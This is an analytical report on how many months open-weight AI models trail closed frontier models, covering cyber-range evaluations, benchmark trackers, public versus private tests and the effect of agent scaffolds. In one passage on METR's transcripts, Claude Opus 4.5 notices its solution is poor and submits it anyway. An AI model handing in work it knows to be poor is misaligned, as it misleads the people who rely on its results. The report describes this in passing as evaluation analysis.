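AISI published a clearer result in December. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model with a closed model from June 2026 on three new ranges, which have stronger security measures than the old ones. The two performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so it trailed Mythos 5 by between 4 and 5 months at release. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes Mythos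 5 as six months old, which is the running lag in December.

Both models ran in the same agent setup, with Mythos 5's safeguards disabled. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi's hacking ability before release. If the reduction worked, Kimi's lag on other long tasks could be shorter than its lag on the ranges.

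AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. On long exercises, the lag of 4 to 5 months is shorter than either July figure and about the same as the July lags on short tasks. This result shows that an open model can come within 5 months of the closed frontier on work with many dependent steps. Determining whether the lag grows with task length would also require a short-task result for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

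### The lag as preparation time

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare and considers 4 to 7 months short. It supports the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest now in basic security and AI-assisted defense.

In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If they did, AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months would put comparable open models between August and November. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues likened to Mythos Preview, was out by mid-September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 is at the long end of AISI's range. The July estimate proved fairly accurate for the autumn, although only one such forecast can be checked so far.

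Defenders can have less time to prepare than the measured lag. Their time starts when they gain access to the closed model. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off, but the public versions have those safeguards and may refuse some legitimate security work. The time can also end before an open model matches the closed model's average score. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps in July, but it completed the whole attack once in ten tries, and an attacker can keep trying cheaply. AISI put the cost of one full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

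## Benchmark trackers and the difference between public and private tests

Open models trailed further on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, than on the public SWE-bench Verified. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern. When Håvard Ihle announced the results on 28 May 2026 (Backlist, 2026), open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the 8 private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the 9 public ones.

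The researchers set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. They measured the lag from when the first closed model crossed a threshold to when the first open model did. For example, OpenAI's closed o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on each. The study has about 110 data points. No benchmark has results for every important model, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have changed each gap, and reject the data point if so. They overruled it in several cases, always to accept a data point it had rejected.

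These lags tend to be longer than first-match lags because the study counts every gap that a new open model closes. Suppose the best open model scores 20% and a new one scores 40%. One closed model reached 30% a year before the new open model, and another reached 40% five months before it. The first-match rule gives a lag of 5 months, but the study records lags of 12 and 5 months, which average 8.5. This method produced a data point of about ten months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, although the model was less than ten months behind. The figure of 8 to 10 months for private tests is therefore not directly comparable with the first-match lags of 5 to 7 months from METR's data.

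Few of the 17 benchmarks involve long agentic work. METR's time horizons and Terminal-Bench do, but Terminal-Bench's scores come from submissions that used different scaffolds. Most of the others consist of mathematics problems, knowledge quizzes and puzzles.

### The earlier WeirdML analysis

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis by the same researchers, used only WeirdML, the private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that they also run. That version of WeirdML had 19 tasks. A model got five tries at the code in each run, and its best try counted.

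On WeirdML, open models took over a year to match GPT-4. R1 appeared four months after o1-preview but did not catch up with the closed reasoning models, and R1-0528 still fell short of o1. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had caught up, and the researchers tentatively concluded that the gap wasn't shrinking. Closed models kept improving. Ihle later reported a score of 79.3% for GPT-5.3, while a score of about 43% was comparable to o1's.

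### Why open models do worse on private tests

One explanation is that developers may fail to remove public test questions from their training data, or may train toward a test on purpose. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a subtler explanation involving training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and their followers later buy similar ones at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test that someone can imitate with an environment. He presumes that they focus "slightly more on benchmarks" than the leading American companies, but calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

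Weaker generalization would produce much the same scores as tuning to public tests. Lambert names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as unusual tests on which open models are very far behind, and he finds that open models lose track of what they are doing in long sessions sooner than Claude or OpenAI's Codex. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to write fresh private questions of the same kind as those in a public test. A model that did worse on the private ones would probably have been tuned to the public ones, while a model that did equally well on both but badly on new kinds of task would have a problem with generalization. The 17 benchmarks include no such pair of public and private tests.

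The private benchmarks also cover different subjects from the public ones. The study found the largest gap on reasoning benchmarks, but all three are private, so it can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of subject.

Poor serving is another possible cause. Evaluators who want to protect private questions often use outside inference providers, and a faulty provider lowers an open model's score. At the closed frontier's pace between August 2025 and April 2026, explaining the whole difference of about 4 months would take a loss of about 4.4 points on Epoch AI's index. Using Epoch AI's estimated slopes, that loss would lower a model's score from 50% to about 41% on WeirdML and from 50% to about 28% on ARC-AGI. An evaluator could plausibly miss the drop on WeirdML but would be unlikely to miss the one on ARC-AGI.

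How the model was served probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek V4 Pro still trailed by more on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified when CAISI ran the model itself.

Closed models may have had an advantage on some of the private tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Evaluators send the ARC-AGI questions to closed models through the developers' own services, and to open models through other companies' servers. If closed developers used the questions they had access to to improve their models, those models reached the score thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag measured on private tests is too long.

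The data show that open models trail closed models by more on this set of private tests than on public ones. Differences in how the models were served are unlikely to be the only cause, but the data don't show how much of the difference comes from tuning, generalization or the tests' subject matter.

### One model on two versions of an index

In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index just after testing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored 55 on the old version and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or held-out answers. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi fell to 46, widening the gap from 3 points to 12.

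Much of the extra 9 points must come from the particular tests that Artificial Analysis added, dropped or revised, because the larger share of private tests can't plausibly explain it all. According to the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, five private tests make up 60% of the new version, but four of them were already in the old version, some in earlier editions, with a combined weight of 45%. If Kimi's gap were one fixed amount on all private tests and another on all public ones, it would have to trail by 36 points on private tests and lead by 24 on public ones to produce both overall gaps. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 65.7 on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly below Opus 5.5's 66.4.

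The largest addition in coding was FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the company Cognition. An agent edits a real open-source project and is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports scores of 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's open model thus beat Google's closed model from the same month on a private test so new that developers had little chance to tune for it. These scores don't put open models at the frontier, because Argon was well behind the overall leaders.

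### The trackers with the shortest lags

Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. Like Epoch AI's index, it uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. The charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* use each model's highest-scoring effort setting.

Raschka's lags come from this index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level, when its weights came out. The lag would be 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model through its own service. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 when its weights came out on 1 December. Ergo's lag matters to anyone who wants an American open model, but it doesn't lengthen the lag of open models as a group, because Kimi was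 already ahead of it.

On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi trailed it by 31, more than twice the 14 points by which it led Ergo.

The result for Kimi K3, from July, depends heavily on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares the model's position on the old Intelligence Index with a preliminary ECI score. Each range in the table runs from the first-match lag at the low end to the last-beaten lag at the high end.

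| Index | Closed models just above and below Kimi K3 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | Not given | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Raschka counts from the release of the weights, while scaling01 counts from the announcement on 16 July. Moonshot had promised to release the weights on 27 July, and counting from that day would add about 0.4 months to both of scaling01's ranges.

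Agentic and coding tests made up 58% of the Intelligence Index in July. The preliminary ECI score came mostly from mathematics, science and knowledge tests, and on FrontierMath Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then 7 months old. scaling01 prefers the ECI as a measure of general ability and treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That preference is less convincing for long software tasks, since a model can be weak at research mathematics and still be a good programmer. But scaling01 also objects that the coding tests in the Intelligence Index are short, so neither index measures the lag on long tasks well.

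Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ even more. The tracker in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, put it only 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while CAISI put it about 8 months behind. The choice of tests probably explains the tracker's shorter lag. The match with Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range line, can't explain it, because the tracker measures lag from the earliest closed model of any kind with the same score.

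### Different tests for each period

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that no single scale suits all years because each benchmark is informative only for a period, until models master it. They therefore divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic periods, and average four tests for each of the first and last periods. The agentic tests cover command-line work, software engineering, web research and banking tasks.

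On the agentic tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6 months. In the reasoning period, R1-0528 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models catch up with the first closed model of each period in half the time they needed in the previous period.

The halving depends on which closed model the count starts from. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because they consider it the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the agentic tests. If the count starts from GPT-5.2, the time falls from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. The early period has a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, the last closed leader of that period, after 7.5 months, which is shorter than the 8.5 months of the reasoning period.

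When all the good models score near the maximum on an old test, their scores hide most of the real difference between them. Using new tests for each period avoids this, but lags from different periods then no longer measure the same ability. The time open-weight models took to reach o1-preview's level shows how much the choice of tests matters even within one period.

| Measure | First open model to reach o1-preview's level | Wait |
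|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| Reasoning tests (Cloutier and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| WeirdML | None by August 2025 | Over 11 months |

Cloutier and colleagues don't treat their scores as a full measure of usefulness. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work because, they say, Anthropic's products are better. They add that developers can easily raise scores on public tests by training on imitations of them.

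### Is the lag shrinking?

In July 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Kimi K3 had cut the gap between open and closed models from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. He called it the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. He considered K3's success more substantial than R1's because DeepSeek had been quick to adopt reasoning, whereas Moonshot had improved its data, architecture and training across the board. He judged the gap from K3's rankings rather than calculating it, but Raschka's 3.1 months and scaling01's ECI range are both close to his estimate.

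The 17-benchmark study found the opposite trend. The gap it measured was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth was real. Serving faults on the private tests can't explain the growth on the public ones. METR's first-match lags also grew between R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

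But the study ended before Kimi K3, and a trend measured from R1 starts at the lowest point. The researchers had also expected DeepSeek V4 to shorten the gap more than it did. They agreed that an official ARC-AGI-2 score near the one CAISI measured would add some data points of about 5 months, alongside others of 8 to 9 months. They left out CAISI's result because its setup differed.

Raschka's release-day lags show no clear trend. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has roughly halved since R1 but is only seven days shorter than in July 2024.

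A few months of scores also cannot show a trend. In April 2026 the best open models were 6 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By October, after two months without a flagship release from Chinese developers, the gap had reached 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut it to 3. The index itself changed several times in between. Forecasts are just as sensitive to the choice of index. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

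Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* reports an average lag of just under 5 months across 18 separate measures, almost flat over the whole period. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures grew moderately. This helps to explain the disagreement, because whether open models appear to be catching up or falling behind depends on the subject measured. Doubleword sells services for running models, and the forecast in the post's title was too optimistic, since by Raschka's count the best open model was still 93 days behind on 3 December.

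On public software tests, the evidence favors a shrinking lag, but these tests are also the easiest to tune models for. Private tests provide too little evidence to confirm the trend, because METR's open-weight results stop in November 2025 and FrontierCode 2.0 has existed only since October 2026.

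## What happens to the lag when the scaffold changes

Many of the agentic scores used to measure these lags come from models that ran in different scaffolds. In METR's June 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 ran in Triframe, while the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in a simpler scaffold. So part of a measured lag could come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

### Which scaffold METR used for each model

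The data file that METR published with that evaluation names the agent each model ran in.

| Name in METR's file | Models |
|---|---|
| modular-public | GPT-4, GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| duet | o1-preview |
| flock | o1 |
| flock-public (Triframe) | All six DeepSeek and Qwen models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| flock-secret | o3, o4-mini |

Modular is a simple loop of action and result, which METR describes as very similar to the ReAct loop that CAISI used. Triframe adds planning and rating before every action. Judging by their names, flock and flock-secret appear to be variants of Triframe.

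METR uses practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, rather than trying to use the same one for all. It chooses among ReAct, Triframe, the developers' own coding agents and other scaffolds, then adjusts the chosen one to remove spurious failures. METR ran all six open models on Triframe with slight modifications, and cautioned that another scaffold might bring out much more of their ability. The entry for o1 is named "o1_elicited", which suggests that METR put extra work into that model. This matters for R1-0528, because o1 is its first match.

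Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only closed model that ran in the same scaffold as the open models. Its horizon was 54.2 minutes, compared with 31.2 for R1-0528. At 4 months per doubling, that difference corresponds to 3.2 months of progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also came out 3.1 months before R1-0528, so the total lag is 6.3 months. The next table repeats the calculation for the other DeepSeek models.

| Open model | Lag with both models in Triframe | First-match lag, mixed scaffolds |
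|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 months | 3.0 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.8 months | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 6.3 months | 5.7 months |

Each lag changes by less than a month. Differences in scaffolds therefore don't seem to explain why DeepSeek's models trailed in METR's 2025 data. However, the check uses only one closed model, and Triframe may have suited Claude better or worse than it suited DeepSeek.

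### How far a better scaffold could move the lag

Suppose a new scaffold multiplies the open model's horizon by k and the closed model's by c. The converted lag becomes

new lag = D × log2( (c × closed horizon) / (k × open horizon) ) = old lag − D × log2(k / c)

A scaffold change affects the lag only through the ratio k/c. A scaffold that doubles both models' horizons leaves the lag unchanged, while one that lengthens only the closed model's horizon increases it.

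| Open model's relative gain, k/c | Lag falls by, if D = 3.6 months | If D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 months | 1.0 months |
| 1.25 | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.5 | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7.0 months |

A scaffold improvement that raises an open-weight model's score by a given amount shortens the lag by fewer months when closed models are improving quickly, because they make the same gain in less time.

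Under the first-match rule, the lag changes in jumps. R1-0528 would need a relative gain of 26% to reach o1's horizon. Any smaller gain would leave its lag at 5.7 months, but a gain slightly above 26% would make Claude 3.7 Sonnet the first match and cut the lag to 3.1 months. The lag would also fall to 3.1 months if METR's extra work accounted for a little over a fifth of o1's horizon. To match o3, R1-0528 would need a scaffold that nearly tripled its horizon without lengthening o3's.

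### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Critics of METR's measurements have often asked whether its plain scaffolds hold models back. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this for two closed models. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, have optimized for their own models. Codex runs a simple loop with a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search code or plan. Both use far more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

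METR had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it measured both models again in their developers' agents. Where the new agent did much worse, METR read the transcripts to check whether its own setup was the cause. In some cases, its scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

Neither agent did clearly better. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. GPT-5 may have done worse in Codex than in Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In a reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a member of METR's team added that METR had also tried other scaffolds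 from the research literature.

Part of the reason may be that people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, checking in on the agent as it works, while METR's tasks leave the agent on its own. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed its four-step plan before noticing that its solution was poor, then submitted it anyway.

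This suggests that c is near 1 when a closed model moves from METR's scaffold to its developer's. Horizon estimates are too imprecise to show that c is exactly 1, and a sizable gain could go unnoticed. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, could plausibly do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubts that the gain would exceed a factor of 2. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2 would add 3.6 months to an open model's lag.

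METR's general scaffolds don't suit all models equally either. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The comparison included no open models, so it provides no evidence about k.

### Swaps that include open models

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI concludes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. But these figures are the largest differences between scaffolds, so a model that already runs in a good one has less to gain.

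CAISI scored Kimi at 56% and Claude Opus 4 at 67%, which put Kimi at least 5.5 months behind. These scores give a rough idea of how unequal gains from a scaffold could change the lag. If a new scaffold raised Kimi's score by the full 15 points, to 71%, and left Opus 4's unchanged, Kimi would pass Opus 4 and the 5.5-month minimum would no longer hold. If Opus 4 also gained 11 points, as GPT-5 did, it would reach 78% and Kimi would still be at least 5.5 months behind.

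An earlier analysis, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), found a much larger difference for an open model. R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools they were given, which made the whole run fail. They add that developers optimize their models for some scaffolds more than others, and that some scaffolds make several attempts and submit the best one.

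Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest experiment, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. It covered 9 models and 9 benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On some benchmarks, they used both a specialist scaffold written for that benchmark and a generalist one with the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialist scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random set of 50 tasks from the full benchmark, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code.

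The next table gives each model's lower and higher score in two scaffolds. The last column shows how much the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose from the lower score to the higher. When models start from very different scores, comparing them by odds is fairer than comparing them by percentage points.

| Test | Model | Weights | Lower score | Higher score | Odds multiplied by |
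|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Brand and Denain) | **DeepSeek-R1-0528** | Open | 33% | 57.6% | 2.8 |
| | GPT-4o | Closed | 23% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 62.3% | 70.2% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (Kapoor and colleagues) | **DeepSeek-V3-0324** | Open | 10% | 24% | 2.8 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 26% | 50% | 2.8 |
| | GPT-5 | Closed | 12% | 46% | 6.2 |
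| | o4-mini, low effort | Closed | 6% | 54% | 18 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (Kapoor and colleagues) | **DeepSeek-V3-0324** | Open | 9% | 18% | 2.2 |
| | **gpt-oss-120b** | Open | 9% | 11% | 1.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 31% | 36% | 1.2 |
| | GPT-5 | Closed | 11% | 27% | 2.9 |

Open models did not consistently gain more than closed ones. R1-0528 gained the most in the first group, but DeepSeek reported its higher score itself, and the three models didn't all switch between the same two scaffolds. On the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, OpenAI's models gained far more than DeepSeek's, while V3-0324 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by the same factor. How well a model fits its scaffold seems to matter more than whether its weights are open. Most of these scores come from single runs on about 50 tasks, so a difference of a few points could be luck.

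A scaffold that suits OpenAI's models badly can hide the lag. Judged by their lower scores on SWE-bench Verified Mini, DeepSeek's V3-0324 is ahead of o4-mini and almost level with GPT-5, which came out more than four months after V3-0324. Judged by their higher scores, GPT-5 solves nearly twice as many tasks as V3-0324, and o4-mini solves more than twice as many. An evaluator who tried only a scaffold that suited OpenAI's models badly would have concluded that DeepSeek had caught up.

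The lag on these leaderboards can rarely be converted into months, because their oldest closed models date from February 2025, just before V3-0324. They do give a lower limit on the lag for gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. On CORE-Bench Hard, a closed model from February matched or beat it in both scaffolds, so gpt-oss-120b was at least 5 months behind in either one.

### A jump on CORE-Bench

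Closed models can also gain a lot from a change of scaffold. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's specialist scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code, in runs that the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted. The Claude Code score rose to 95.5% after a manual check of the grading, and the leaderboard's maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

The results of other Claude models changed by different amounts between the two scaffolds. The figures below are from the leaderboard and the *CORE-Agent* results page.

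| Closed model | Released | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 29% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 38% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 42% | 78% |

With CORE-Agent, the first closed model to pass 45% was Opus 4.1, in August 2025, while with Claude Code it was Sonnet 4, in May. An open model that scored 45% would therefore trail by two to three months more if evaluators measured the closed frontier with Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent.

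The gap between open and closed models would widen even more in points. DeepSeek V3.1, the best open model in CORE-Agent, scored 20%. That is 22 points below Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold and 58 points below Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The leaderboard has no result for V3.1 in Claude Code, so the 58-point gap is between a model in a weak scaffold and one in a strong scaffold.

The scaffold may not have caused the whole jump. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a later test on 39 CORE-Bench tasks in which Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent, nearly double its 42% on the leaderboard. It scored the same with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The tasks and grading may have differed from the leaderboard's, but the result makes it hard to attribute the lower score to CORE-Agent's design alone.

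Opus 4.5's total was the same in both scaffolds, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded in one and failed in the other. Changing the scaffold may therefore add or remove a particular ability without changing the benchmark score.

### One open model in eight scaffolds

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its model of the same name, has the most detailed scaffold comparison for a recent open model. It compares eight scaffold configurations, three of which are modes of DeepSeek's own harness, on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, another agentic benchmark. Only the scaffold's prompts, tools and rules for taking turns changed, while the model, its settings and the tasks stayed the same.

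| Scaffold | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The differences between scaffolds are large enough to change V4.1-Flash's rank, though DeepSeek treats these results as a sign that the model works well in any scaffold. On DeepSWE, where the report lists Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and Kimi K3 at 67.5%, V4.1-Flash is slightly ahead of Opus 5 in mini-SWE and behind Kimi K3 in OpenCode. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it beats Opus 5's 89.1% in two of the eight configurations and falls short in the other six.

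On both benchmarks, DeepSeek's main comparison uses the highest of the eight scores. DeepSeek has a good reason for this on DeepSWE, whose official setup uses mini-SWE. But the comparison with Opus 5 uses the best of eight known results for the open model and only one result for Opus 5, which might also score higher with a different scaffold. The report's results for closed models also don't go back far enough to convert any of these differences into months.

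The simplest scaffolds did best on both tests, and the open model did well without a special agent from DeepSeek. Mini-SWE gives a model little more than a command line. More elaborate scaffolds, including DeepSeek's own Standard mode, did worse. METR had a similar experience with Claude Code and Codex.

A better scaffold would probably not close the gap on harder work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. DeepSeek used its Minimal mode for that test. Minimal mode was the best of eight configurations on the easier version of the benchmark, so there is little reason to expect the other seven to score much higher. DeepSeek also acknowledges that a gap remains on the most difficult tasks.

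Other open models' results differ less between scaffolds. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard ranks Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 27th in Kimi CLI, Moonshot's own agent, 28th in OpenCode and 31st in Claude Code. MiniMax M2.7 does slightly better in Claude Code than in OpenCode. The runs used different effort settings, so the scaffold may not be the only cause of these differences.

### Do models keep their order?

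A first-match lag depends only on the order of the scores, while a lag converted from a score gap also depends on their size. If a new scaffold raised every score without changing their order, first-match lags would stay the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga that found roughly this pattern across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Absolute scores were hard to predict when the scaffold changed, but the rank order remained stable.

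Results from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are less reassuring. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. By comparison, the top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points.

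Some of that variation does not come from switching scaffolds. When teams submitted the same model in a scaffold of the same name on different dates, results still differed by a median of 5.4 points. In one case, three such submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, probably because the team kept improving the scaffold without renaming it.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether a scaffold's advantage carries over from one model to another. In six of nine comparisons, the advantage differed between models by more than chance would explain. The ranking of two scaffolds, Agentless and epam-ai-run, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. This means k and c in the formula above usually differ, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for the scaffold. The evidence is observational, since each team chose its own model and may have tuned its scaffold to it.

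How much the scaffold changes the ranking of models also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the rankings are across scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on the web-browsing test Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues had already seen one reason for the low score, which is that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from nearly 0 to 0.58), but a lag measured with one scaffold is more reliable on some benchmarks than on others.

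### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

Many evaluators run every model in the same simple scaffold. SWE-bench runs all language models in mini-SWE-agent to compare them on equal terms. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, does the same with a command-line scaffold called Terminus-2 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI gives the main argument for this approach. Evaluators who customize the scaffold for each model risk tuning it to the test, and the scores then partly measure the evaluators' effort.

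A common scaffold can still favor some models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation gives every model an Anthropic-style file editor and an OpenAI-style patching tool. Epoch AI chose these tools because other developers often adopt them, but a model trained with different ones could be at a disadvantage. Common scaffolds also change. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models and hid the older results by default. Comparing an open model's old score with a closed model's new one would overstate the lag.

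Even with a fair scaffold, the test can be too easy to reveal a lag. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results on 1 September 2026, which used mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum.

The alternative is to run each model in the best scaffold available for it. This is closer to how people use the models, because a programmer who pays for Claude usually gets Claude Code with it. Willison notes that a shared prompt makes a comparison fair but leaves out the quality of the developers' harnesses. If Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to work well in their own agents, a common scaffold could understate what closed models can do and make the lag look too short. METR's results suggest the effect is small on its tasks,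 while the CORE-Bench results suggest it can sometimes be large.

Developers of open models now build their own scaffolds too. Moonshot has Kimi CLI, and DeepSeek has its own scaffold and plans to develop future models and scaffolds together. If open and closed models gain equally from this work, the lag stays the same. But evaluators could distort the measured lag if they run closed models in polished products and open models in whatever scaffold is at hand.

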